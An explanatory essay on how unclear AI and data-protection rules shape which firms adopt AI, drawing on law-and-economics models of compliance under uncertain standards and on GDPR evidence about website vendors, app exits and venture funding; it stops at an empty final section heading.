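# How Regulatory Ambiguity Shapes Which Actors Adopt and Control AI

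## What regulatory ambiguity is and why firms respond to it differently

Regulatory ambiguity is doubt about what a legal rule requires, whom it covers, or how and when the authorities will enforce it. Most new laws create some ambiguity, and many new laws now cover artificial intelligence (AI), from the European Union's AI Act to American statutes on hiring software. Regulators also apply older rules on privacy, credit and medicine to AI. Organisations therefore have to decide whether to use AI before courts and agencies have settled what many of these rules mean. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how European regulators learn from practice, connects much of the doubt to the task of translating abstract legal requirements into tests that a company can run. It cites studies and surveys that link the doubt to hesitant investment and uneven preparation.

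According to a common argument, the organisations that hold back from using AI when rules are unclear are mostly small and careful, while those that go ahead are either large enough to absorb a mistake or not much concerned about making one. If that is right, unclear rules change which organisations use AI as well as how much it is used. This effect would be a selection of deployers, as distinct from a change in how any one organisation behaves. Under the AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer that screens applicants with one, and a provider is an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

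### Ambiguity and strictness

Doubt about content is doubt about what the law requires. Statutes use words such as "reasonable", "substantial" and "material", and a firm has to guess how a court will interpret them. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) gives an example from American tax law. In 2004 Congress imposed a punitive tax regime on companies that moved their legal home abroad, but spared any company with "substantial business activities" in the new country. The tax authorities took ten years and three attempts to interpret those words. They started with a list of factors, a safe harbour and worked examples, replaced these with an unexplained list of factors, and finally set a threshold of a quarter of the group's employees, pay, assets and income.

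Doubt about scope concerns whether a rule applies to a given firm or product. The AI Act places heavy duties on any system classed as high-risk because of its use (for example in hiring or credit) or its role in a regulated product. A small recruiter whose software only sorts applications by keyword may be unsure whether that software is high-risk. Doubt about enforcement concerns when duties begin, which authority will enforce them, and how strictly, and it can remain even when a law is precise about duties and coverage.

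Strictness, meaning how much a rule requires once everyone knows what it means, is separate from ambiguity. The quarter-share test in the tax example would be far less strict at one-twentieth, but just as clear. A ban on some use of AI is as strict as a rule can be and may be completely clear, while a duty to adopt "appropriate" safeguards, backed by a token fine, is lax and unclear. Guidance reduces ambiguity without changing strictness, whereas an exemption for small firms makes the rule less strict for them and may create new ambiguity about who qualifies.

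Regulators have several ways to reduce doubt. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the law. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises chosen firms as they test a product and advises them on how the rules apply to it. In a no-action letter, a regulator tells one firm that it does not intend to act against a practice the firm has described. Any firm that can afford to follow a harmonised standard can use it, but sandboxes and no-action letters settle matters mainly for the firms that obtain them, so unequal access can leave some firms less certain than others about the same rules.

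### What it means to control AI

Control of AI can mean running the systems, supplying them, or settling what the rules about them mean. An organisation that runs a system decides whose application, loan or face it processes and what happens to the result. A supplier has power over every customer's system through its design choices. This power is greatest with a general-purpose AI model, which the AI Act defines as a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

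Economists describe the supply side of a market by its concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold most of the market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares in percent. Ten equal firms give an index of 1,000, and two give 5,000. Unclear rules could raise concentration by driving business towards established firms. Concentration rose temporarily among suppliers of website tools after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018.

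Settling what the rules mean is the least visible form of control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that well-resourced market participants have an advantage at every stage, because they can pay lobbyists while a rule is in draft, supply technical knowledge that officials lack, and litigate the rule's limits afterwards. Raskolnikov describes a less conspicuous route through the market for legal advice. Suppose a tax benefit depends on the transfer of "substantially all" of a company's assets. Lawyers first advise, with moderate confidence, that 80 percent should be enough. Some deals go ahead, the regulator says nothing, and lawyers start to treat 80 percent as safe. They then advise, with moderate confidence, that a lower percentage should be enough. Because clients always prefer the cheaper reading, the threshold moves only downward until the government intervenes. In Raskolnikov's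 deliberately extreme illustration, the chance that a client's position is lawful falls from 91 percent to 19 percent without any change in the law.

He calls this account somewhat speculative because it rests on his own years in practice and on conversations with other lawyers. If it holds for AI, firms that stay in a market where the law is unclear gain a say in what that law comes to mean, unlike the firms that left.

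### Four claims in one

The argument that unclear rules change who runs AI contains four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Small firms leave more often than large ones.
2. Careful firms leave more often than careless ones.
3. The firms that remain are more concentrated, or less careful, than the earlier population of firms.
4. Ambiguity is the cause, and not strictness.

Here, "leaving" includes switching a system off and never adopting one. "Small" often means a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), which in EU usage has fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets.

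Researchers can easily observe a firm's size, but its care is much harder to observe because a firm that stays in a regulated market may have begun to look careful only after the law took effect. Researchers need a sign of care that predates the law, such as a record of testing, and few datasets contain one. They cannot use size as a proxy for care, since many small firms are careless and some very large ones are scrupulous. They also need separate evidence about the composition of the remaining market, because exits can concentrate a market without making any firm in it less careful.

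It is hardest to establish whether ambiguity itself causes firms to respond as they do. The ideal comparison would be one where a rule becomes clearer while its duties and penalties stay the same, as when a regulator publishes guidance on an existing rule or a court defines a disputed phrase. More often, a new law is both strict and vague, so a before-and-after study can't separate the effects of strictness from those of vagueness.

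### How much care an uncertain standard induces

Economic theory gives reasons to expect firms to respond differently to regulatory ambiguity. The usual starting point is a model of care under vague law in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. The model describes how a profit-maximising party behaves when it must act before it knows where a court will set the standard.

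In a simple version of the model, a firm chooses a level of care x, which might be the effort it spends on testing a hiring tool for bias. Care costs c(x). The firm does not know how much care the regulator will later regard as sufficient, but it has a view of the odds, and F(x) is the chance that x will satisfy the standard. If x falls short, the firm pays a penalty D. It therefore chooses x to minimise

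c(x) + [1 − F(x)] · D

When everyone knows the standard is m, F jumps from zero to one at m. A firm that does less than m pays the penalty D for certain, and doing more wastes money, so the firm does exactly m as long as that costs less than D.

With an uncertain standard the jump becomes a slope. One more unit of care costs c′(x) and reduces the expected penalty by f(x) · D, where f(x) is the rate at which F rises at that point. The firm adds care as long as the saving exceeds the cost. Suppose its beliefs about the standard follow a bell curve centred on m, with standard deviation σ. The height of such a curve at its centre is about 0.4/σ. A firm that has already reached m, the likeliest location of the standard, therefore still gains from further care if

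σ < 0.4 · D / c′(m)

When doubt is modest, σ is small and the inequality holds. A little extra care greatly reduces the chance of a penalty, so the firm goes past m, unless the total cost of care is so high that it prefers to take none and risk the penalty. This is overcompliance, which means doing more than the law requires, or giving up a lawful activity, to avoid sanction. When doubt is large, the bell curve is wide and flat. Another week of testing hardly changes the chance of a penalty, so the firm saves its money and stops short of m.

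Calfee and Craswell trace the result to two opposed incentives. A firm has less reason to take care if it might escape liability altogether, but more reason if a little extra care might free it from liability. They show that overcompliance can occur even when courts err equally often in both directions, and that risk aversion makes it more likely. Overcompliance depends, however, on a sudden jump in the penalty at the legal line. If a firm that narrowly misses the standard pays only for the additional harm it caused, the incentive to overcomply disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care.

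Raskolnikov re-ran their simulations. The figures below come from one of these runs, where the variable is the level of a harmful activity, such as driving speed, so a lower number means more care. The socially best level is 500, and the uncertain standard is also centred on 500.

| Spread of the uncertain standard (standard deviation) | Activity level chosen | Compared with the best level of 500 | Chance that the choice is lawful |
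|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | practically equal | 100% |
| 50 | 425 | more careful | 93% |
| 100 | 407 | most careful | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | more careful | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | equal | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | less careful | 45% |

Raskolnikov urges caution about scenarios at the bottom of such tables, which assume so much doubt that even a perfectly careful actor would face a substantial risk of liability. Real laws are seldom that obscure. Laboratory evidence suggests a larger role for undercompliance. In *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016), participants chose an activity level under a standard that varied more or less widely. They overcomplied only when the variation was low, and as it grew, compliant choices gradually gave way to undercompliance. A company with a legal department may behave differently from participants facing abstract payoffs, but the experiment suggests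 that the careful response to vagueness is less robust than undercompliance.

The last column of the table bears on an old defence of vague law, that uncertainty keeps people well clear of the line. Many regulators believe this, and the US Supreme Court has reasoned in the same way. Raskolnikov answers that extra care is not the same as lawful conduct. In one of his own simulations, where the standard is centred on 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, reducing doubt from medium to low leads the firm to cut its care from 0.60 to 0.55 because it knows better how much care the law requires. Its chance of being lawful nevertheless rises from 84 to 98 percent.

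Calfee and Craswell did not examine the option of doing nothing at all. Raskolnikov includes it, and it is the option that matters for which firms become deployers. A firm that would earn B from a system deploys it only if B exceeds the lowest total cost of care and expected penalty the firm can reach. Legal uncertainty that raises this total drives out the firms with the smallest B first. Whether those are the small firms, the careful ones or some other group depends on how c, D and B differ from firm to firm, which the model alone does not specify.

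### The value of waiting

A firm can adopt a system now, reject it for good, or wait. The value of waiting is what a firm gains by delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse investment until it knows the rules. Suppose a deployment requires an outlay I that the firm cannot recover, and there is a probability p that the rule will forbid the deployment. A firm that waits avoids an expected loss of p · I but gives up the profit it would have made in the meantime. It waits when the expected loss is larger than that profit.

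Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, models a firm that expects a tax reform of unknown severity. The firm stops investing as the reform approaches, saves up cash and projects, and then invests in a burst once it knows the new rate. The pause is short if the uncertainty is small, and if the reform is far off, the firm keeps investing for a while before it pauses. Stokey argues that the same logic applies to other kinds of policy.

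Stokey's result assumes that the opportunity will still be there later, which fits some uses of AI better than others. If rivals can seize the opportunity immediately, firms race to be first instead of waiting. A hospital considering software for its own wards can postpone the decision and lose little besides time, but a start-up selling a screening tool in a crowded market may find that rivals have taken the customers. Firms must also pay salaries and rent while they wait, so a delay that a large, rich company can absorb may put a poorer one out of business. Stokey's model has a single representative firm, so this difference by size is an addition to her argument. Of the empirical studies she surveys on uncertainty and investment, some report a substantial effect and others a small one.

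### Fixed compliance costs

A compliance cost is fixed if meeting the rule costs about the same for firms of any size. A legal opinion on whether a hiring tool counts as high-risk takes roughly as many hours for a firm with 20 employees as for one with 20,000, but the larger firm spreads the bill over far more revenue. Ambiguity raises these costs because an unclear rule requires outside counsel and perhaps a second opinion, whereas a clear one may only need to be read once by a competent employee.

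This is the most familiar reason to expect small firms to leave first. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, describes how costs that fall with scale favour large firms, discourage new entrants and concentrate the market. It also describes the opposite case, in which lighter rules or laxer enforcement for small firms make growth expensive.

Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* uses detailed occupation data to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance tasks. This share rises with firm size and then falls. It is about 47 percent greater at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that the mid-sized firms also bear 18 percent more than large ones, and that the researchers point to fixed costs,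 rules tiered by firm size, and uneven enforcement as likely reasons.

This qualifies the claim about small firms. Fixed costs would explain why compliance costs fall from mid-sized to large firms, but exemptions and inattentive regulators may protect the smallest firms more than fixed costs hurt them. However, the estimates cover American regulation as a whole, and they count only the labour of operating firms, so they miss firms that never started because of the expected legal costs.

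### Firms with little to lose

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay the penalty it risks, so the penalty does little to deter it. Shavell (1986) formally analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make it liable for $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. It therefore engages in risky activities too readily and takes too little care in them. It also has little reason to insure, since seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses it would never bear.

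The problem depends more on how a firm's assets compare with the harm it could cause than on the firm's size. Shavell's example of a judgment-proof party is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

His model also shows why clarity matters to such parties. Under strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes, those with very low assets take no care, and care then rises gradually with wealth. Under a negligence rule with a known standard, a party that takes proper care escapes liability altogether, which is enough to induce full care even in some parties whose assets fall short of the harm they might cause. An uncertain standard weakens this incentive because proper care no longer guarantees escape from liability. Ambiguity should therefore make moderately poor firms less careful, and a clear rule should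 make some of them careful again, though not those with almost no assets.

The model of uncertain standards supports the same conclusion. A firm's assets cap the penalty D that it can pay, and as D falls, the range of uncertainty over which the firm overcomplies shrinks proportionally. Under the same vague rule and with the same costs of care, a firm with substantial assets may do more than the law requires while a firm with few assets does less. A firm's assets may therefore explain behavior that outsiders attribute to its scruples.

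### Why large companies dislike vague rules too

Large firms don't necessarily profit from vague rules or want more of them. Their lobbyists constantly ask for clearer rules, even though a big corporation with diversified shareholders should be nearly indifferent to risk. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain this by how regulators choose their targets. A regulator with limited staff goes after the worst violations, so a firm is more likely to be penalized the further it falls short of compliance.

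Their example is a livestock farm that must avoid being a "significant" polluter and does not know whether the regulator will accept a farm that captures 25, 50 or 90 percent of its waste. Let x be the share it captures, a the share the regulator eventually requires, and S the sanction. The farm minimises

c(x) + S · ∫ₓ¹ [1 − F(a)] da

Suppose the possible standards are spread more widely around the same average. A more lenient standard doesn't help a farm that would already have complied, but a harsher one increases the farm's shortfall and makes enforcement more likely. The wider spread therefore lowers the farm's expected profit, even if the farm isn't averse to risk. If enforcement didn't target larger shortfalls, more uncertainty could raise or lower that profit.

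Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for more clarity about acceptable tax planning. Three-quarters said yes. This fits the theory, but firms that were merely cautious would also have said yes, and the answer didn't commit them to paying more tax.

The same paper argues that uncertainty does not always harm firms. A firm with no aversion to risk is indifferent to uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of the sanction, as long as the averages stay the same. An owner whose savings are in the business is probably more averse to risk, which is one reason doubt about enforcement may weigh more on small firms. Greater legal uncertainty can help a firm that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator, for example through a no-action letter.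 Such a regulator approves only proposals that exceed what it thinks the law requires by a comfortable margin. A wider range of possible readings gives the firm a better chance that the regulator's reading will be lenient enough for approval, while a very harsh reading only leads to the refusal the firm would have received anyway.

Public companies name legal doubt as a problem. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that legal risks were the most widely disclosed kind of AI risk and that large technology firms mentioned them most often. But the category combines regulatory uncertainty with compliance burdens, liability and intellectual property, so the finding doesn't show how much of the concern is about ambiguity. A firm can also disclose a risk without giving up the business that creates it.

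### A worked example

This example, with invented figures, shows how these mechanisms combine. Three firms consider deploying the same kind of AI system under an unclear rule. Legal advice costs €150,000 and leaves a 10 percent chance that the authorities will find a violation.

The first, a careful small firm, expects to earn €300,000 from the system, and a violation would cost it €2 million in penalties and lost business. After subtracting €150,000 for its legal bill and €200,000 for the 10 percent risk of a violation, it expects to lose €50,000, so it stays out. A large firm has the same legal bill and the same 10 percent risk, but a violation would cost it €5 million. It expects to earn €5 million from the system because it has many more customers, which leaves an expected gain of €4.35 million.

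The remaining firm is small and thinly funded. It too would earn €300,000, which its owners expect to withdraw before any penalty arrives, and its assets are only €100,000. It takes no advice, which raises its risk of a penalty to 40 percent. Since it can lose no more than its assets, its expected loss is 40 percent of €100,000, or €40,000. That leaves an expected gain of €260,000, so it goes ahead.

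Now suppose the regulator publishes a clear rule, so that advice costs €30,000 and leaves a risk of 1 percent. The careful firm expects €250,000 and enters. Suppose the clear rule also makes violations easy to spot, and the authorities catch 90 percent of firms that ignore it. The thinly funded firm can still ignore the rule and expect €210,000.

| Firm | Most it can lose | Expected result under the unclear rule | Expected result under the clear rule |
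|---|---|---|---|
| Careful small firm | €2 million | −€50,000 (stays out) | +€250,000 |
| Large firm | €5 million | +€4.35 million | +€4.92 million |
| Thinly funded firm that ignores the rule | €100,000 | +€260,000 | +€210,000 |

A clear rule brings the careful firm into the market, while the thinly funded firm stays and may start to comply. If advice were the only cost of compliance, the thinly funded firm would do better to comply, with an expected payoff of €269,000. It would keep ignoring the rule only if the precautions themselves cost more than about €59,000 on top of the advice. The large firm gains the most money from clarity, €570,000, which is consistent with its preference for clear rules. But it would have stayed in the market under the unclear rule too, with one fewer careful competitor.

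The example also shows that a strict rule can easily be mistaken for an ambiguous one. Suppose the clear rule required €260,000 of testing. The careful firm would expect to lose €10,000 and would again stay out, while the thinly funded firm would carry on as before. An observer counting firms would see the same pattern as under the unclear rule, even though every firm now knew exactly what the law required.

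Keeping out thinly funded firms requires a different measure, such as making assets or insurance a condition of entry. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may also exclude some low-asset parties whose participation would be desirable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of AI rules, examines when a regulator with limited test data can keep out non-compliant providers without excluding compliant ones. Its mechanisms place the burden of proof on providers, which the paper acknowledges may raise the cost of entry and strengthen the position of well-resourced incumbents. Measures against careless firms can therefore exclude careful small ones even when the rules are unambiguous.

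### Whether uncertainty does more harm than regulation

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) argues that uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". Two researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy wrote the commentary, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in April. It responds to an executive order in which President Trump directed his administration to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws in court, and warns that the order could add to the uncertainty. A firm in a state with an AI law would then have to guess both what the law means and whether it will survive.

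The argument rests on the evidence being more consistent for uncertainty than for regulation. Some studies of regulation found that the GDPR reduced revenue and venture funding, while others found that it stimulated privacy-protecting technology. Most studies of uncertainty find that it discourages investment, especially among smaller firms. For example, the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones, and the delay falls when regulators issue objective guidance.

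However, an effect can be consistent without being large, and the commentary does not measure the two effects on a common scale. Some of its evidence also comes from distant fields such as monetary policy, and its subject is innovation, which can decline without any change in who runs the technology. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen write that unpredictable rules hurt both small and large firms, but that large firms are better able to absorb costs, postpone investment or adapt. This supports the claim that small firms fare worse, but does not address whether careful firms do.

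Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen acknowledge that the effect of uncertainty is hard to isolate in the best-studied case, the GDPR. Under the GDPR, some firms turned from radically new products to incremental improvements. Critics usually attribute this shift to the burden of the rules, but Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that it may partly reflect doubt about how to comply. If so, vagueness caused some of the damage blamed on the GDPR's strictness.

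## The GDPR's effects on small and large technology firms

The GDPR is a good test of whether unclear rules favour large firms, because economists have measured how websites, app developers, investors and cloud customers reacted to it. The two most detailed datasets end in 2018 and 2019, before the spread of generative AI, and none of the studies below examines AI companies separately. But they do cover firms that depend on personal data, as many AI products do.

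### What the law required and what it left open

The GDPR limits how organisations collect, use and share the personal data of people in the EU. Its guiding principle is data minimisation, which means a firm should process as little personal data as it can. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) lists firms' main duties, which are to audit how they handle data, encrypt and anonymise it, report breaches, and let people see, correct, transfer and erase their data. Firms outside the EU have the same duties if they target EU residents. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a firm's annual global revenue, whichever is higher. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply.

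Websites had particular reason to worry because most of them run code from outside companies, or vendors, that sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or add social media buttons. Vendors often recognise a visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, and the GDPR treats such cookies as personal data. A site therefore needed a legal basis for sharing data with its vendors, but the two likely ones, consent and "legitimate interest", were both unclear. Most sites that asked for consent in 2018 showed an "OK" button and put the option to refuse behind "More Options", without knowing whether regulators would accept this. Legitimate interest allows processing unless the person's rights and interests outweigh the firm's. Regulators did not explain until 2019 that consent was the most appropriate basis for vendors of this kind.

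Sites were also unsure how responsible they were for their vendors. In July 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a site embedding Facebook's "Like" button shares responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook does with the data later. Some sites outside the EU did not know whether the law covered them, because the European regulators' joint board did not clarify what "targeting" EU residents meant until November 2018.

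Much of this vagueness predates the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) says the law extends and refines a 1995 directive, which already recognised both consent and legitimate interest. Fines in proportion to global revenue were new. A sudden reaction in May 2018 is therefore at least as likely to reflect the new fines as unclear wording, although the fines also raised the potential cost of misinterpreting wording that was already vague.

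### Websites and their vendors

Johnson and colleagues started with the 2,000 most visited websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. Removing duplicates and sites that never loaded left 27,303 sites. An automated browser that appeared to be in France visited each site 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018 and recorded every outside company it contacted. The browser never clicked a consent button, so it recorded the companies that a site loaded without a visitor's explicit consent.

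Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after it, the average had fallen 15 percent to 12.4, with about three-quarters of the cut made within days of the deadline. Over the same period, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the whole vendor market rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. The table shows both changes relative to levels just before the deadline.

| Kind of vendor | Use, after 1 week | Use, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 1 week | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
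|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | 0% | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | −6% | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +5% | +2% | −1% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | −2% | +6% | 0% |
| Social media | −12% | −3% | +4% | −4% |
| Privacy compliance | +23% | +124% | +5% | +56% |

The rise in concentration came from Google and Facebook. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's in 98.9 percent of cases. Sites choosing between Facebook and another social media vendor kept Facebook in 87.2 percent of cases. When Johnson and colleagues exclude the two companies, the concentration index falls by 6 percent. Concentration also rose much more among vendors likely to handle personal data (19 percent) than among the others (6 percent), so personal data became more concentrated too.

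By the end of 2018, the average site used as many vendors as it had before the deadline, and overall concentration had returned almost to its old level. But the later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, emphasises that the increase in concentration persisted in advertising, the category that regulators had scrutinised most. Only a third of the broken links between sites and vendors had returned, and most of the growth came from sites linking to vendors they had not used before.

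The study has no control group, because sites outside the EU also changed their behaviour, and it has only one scan from before the deadline. Johnson and colleagues therefore put most weight on the first week, when few other causes could have produced such an abrupt fall. Separate data on 1,322 of the sites also show an almost flat trend in the preceding months. The recovery is harder to interpret because it mixes fading concern about the law with the ordinary growth of the industry.

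### How concentration can rise while every vendor loses customers

An index of market concentration can rise even when the largest firms are losing business. Suppose ten websites buy from six vendors. Every site uses the largest vendor, six use a medium-sized one, and four small vendors have one customer each. A new law then leads the sites to use fewer vendors.

| Vendor | Customers before | Share before | Customers after | Share after |
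|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 50% | 9 | 56.25% |
| Medium | 6 | 30% | 5 | 31.25% |
| Small A | 1 | 5% | 1 | 6.25% |
| Small B | 1 | 5% | 1 | 6.25% |
| Small C | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| Small D | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| Total links | 20 | 100% | 16 | 100% |

Before the law, the index is 50² + 30² + 4 × 5² = 3,500. After it, the index is 56.25² + 31.25² + 2 × 6.25², or about 4,219. Use has fallen by a fifth and concentration has risen by about a fifth, although the large vendor has lost a customer. If every vendor had lost the same share of its customers, the index would not have changed.

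The real market followed this pattern. In the week after the deadline, Facebook's reach fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent of the sites, and that of Google Analytics, Google's tool for counting visitors, fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent. But Google's share of all links grew from 28.8 to 31.9 percent. The GDPR caused the largest suppliers to lose customers but left them with a larger share of the market. It is unknown whether they could then charge more, because Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices.

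### Why websites kept the largest vendors

Johnson and colleagues explain their results with a model that does not need vague law. For a website that sells advertising space, expected profit is

(1 − 0.04α) · R(q) − p · q

Here q is the amount of each vendor's service that the site uses, p is each service's price, R is the site's revenue from using these services, and α is the site's estimate of the chance that a regulator will find a violation and impose the maximum fine. The threat of a fine works like a tax on revenue. Suppose a vendor adds €1,000 to a site's revenue and costs €980. The site drops the vendor once α exceeds 50 percent, because the expected fine on the extra revenue is then larger than the €20 profit. If the vendor costs €600 instead, the site keeps it whatever α is. Vendors with high costs, which have small market shares in the model, therefore lose customers first.

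A site's α can be high because the rule is clear and the regulator is strict, or because the site can't tell whether it is complying. Both cases look the same in the model, so the rise in concentration alone is not evidence of ambiguity, and the differences between sites are more informative.

Some of the findings suggest that the size of the penalty mattered. Sites with the smallest share of EU visitors tended to cut the most vendors, which makes sense if they were risking a fine of up to 4 percent of global revenue for a small part of their business. Johnson and colleagues found that three months after the deadline, French visitors encountered about six fewer vendors than American visitors on sites with up to 10 percent of their visitors in the EU, but only one fewer on sites with mostly EU visitors.

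Other differences suggest that beliefs about enforcement affected what sites did. Regulators fined none of the website vendors in 2018, and sites gradually added vendors again. This happened by July in the countries where businesses had rated regulators as most lenient, but only by the end of the year where they had rated them as strictest. Doubt about enforcement is a form of ambiguity, but sites may simply have come to expect less enforcement. Even a site that had no doubt it would avoid a fine would add vendors.

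One small result may reflect uncertainty itself. In the first week, sites facing strict regulators cut slightly fewer vendors than sites facing lenient ones. Johnson and colleagues mostly interpret this as a sign that the sites facing strict regulators had prepared early. They add that lenient countries may also have been less predictable, which would have led cautious sites there to cut more. The effect is too small to support a strong conclusion, since a typical difference in strictness changed the number of vendors by about 2 percent.

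Concentration rose by 18 percent on sites that used software to request consent and by 17 percent on other sites. These similar increases suggest that concentration did not rise because visitors consented more readily to companies they knew. Websites may still have preferred Google and Facebook, even though using them required extra compliance work because neither had joined the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' choices. Johnson and colleagues speculate that large vendors offered either a better product or better compliance.

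A website that must drop some of its vendors may keep the large ones because their products earn it more money, which has nothing to do with ambiguity. It may also keep them because it expects them to comply better. A site that cannot judge which vendors obey an unclear law may choose the one with the largest legal department. Ambiguity would then hurt small vendors even if they understood the law themselves, because their customers would doubt their compliance. The data cannot separate these two motives. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives another reason why large firms might gain. Companies that deal directly with consumers, as Google and Facebook do, have an advantage under the GDPR over advertising firms that depend on other companies' websites, and clearer wording would not remove it.

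The size of the websites matters too, because websites decide whether to use a vendor's technology. Sites with more traffic and more advertising cut more vendors in the first week and then led the recovery in vendor use. This fits poorly with the idea that large organisations go ahead while small ones hold back. It looks more like Stokey's pattern, in which a firm pauses until it knows how severe a policy will be and then catches up.

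A cleaner test would compare sites before and after regulators explained the law without changing it. In November 2018 they explained which foreign sites the law covered, and in 2019 they explained its rules on consent. The last scan, on 3 December 2018, was too early to show much about the effect of either explanation.

### Apps that disappeared from Google's store

The largest estimated effects are on mobile apps, many of which come from very small developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until around the time the GDPR took effect, when the number rose to 600,000. About a third of available apps disappeared within three quarters, though they had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage.

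The fall in new apps may matter more to consumers. The number of new apps dropped by 47 percent after the GDPR, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations dropped by 40 percent, so the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

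They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Asked what made compliance difficult, 85 percent named administrative burdens, 48 percent additional costs, and 36 percent a lack of knowledge about the regulation's details. Lack of knowledge comes closest to ambiguity, although a developer can also be ignorant of a clear rule. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps to limit risk, as the theory predicts, and blamed an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". But far more developers named administrative burdens than lack of knowledge. The survey also missed developers who had already left the business.

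In a University of Oxford (2022) response, Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns argue that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. Google had let outdated apps accumulate for a decade, and in December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard. Its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store fell by about a tenth before the GDPR and by another tenth afterwards. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but concluded that the relevant changes came either well before or long after the GDPR.

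The criticism seriously weakens the findings on exit. Janßen and colleagues report that 42 percent of apps from EU developers left in the year after the GDPR, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six distant countries such as India and Japan. They take the similarity to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would have produced the same pattern. They also note that the apps that left had received few updates, which is consistent with a clean-up because Google was removing outdated apps.

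The findings on entry are harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. But Kollnig and Binns point out that Europe produced less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue and less than 11 percent of Apple's, which makes it doubtful that the GDPR alone halved the number of new apps worldwide. The GDPR probably explains some of the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

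### Profits, data and venture funding

Studies of company accounts also find that small firms fared worse. Frey and Presidente compared firms in 61 countries according to their exposure to EU markets. According to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, the study found that profits fell by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent at heavily exposed firms, that small technology firms suffered more than average, and that large IT service providers saw no significant decline. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law and economics of data, cites the same study for a much smaller loss, 2.1 percent of technology firms' profits. Because the two profit figures differ so much, the difference between small and large firms is safer to rely on than either figure.

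If the larger figures are right, profits fell four times as much as sales. This suggests that the GDPR raised firms' costs more than it drove away customers, although a small loss of revenue would produce the same pattern at a firm with high fixed costs. Higher costs are consistent with compliance burdening small firms most, but they do not show whether firms spent the money working out what the law meant or doing what it plainly required.

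Demirer and co-authors compared European and American customers of a cloud-computing provider and found that the GDPR led European firms to store 26 percent less data. According to the survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, this raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because most firms spend little of their budget on data. An AI developer probably spends a larger share on data, so the average may understate the increase in its costs. The survey describes the amounts as "smaller than the rhetoric on either side" and the shift from small firms to large ones as the most robust result in this literature.

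Johnson and colleagues cite research by Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found that venture capital investment in EU technology firms also declined after the GDPR, and that the effect varied with the strictness of the national regulator. This suggests that investors, like websites, feared enforcement. Venture capital goes mostly to young firms, so a fall in funding affects them directly and prevents some from starting.

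Evidence on start-ups themselves is limited. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some start-ups moved into privacy services or found niches that the rules had created, while others left markets or gave up data-intensive business models. They warn that most start-ups fail for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as a lack of funding or customers. Researchers also tend to observe only the firms that survive, so they can miss those that regulation hurt most.

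### Whether careful firms left

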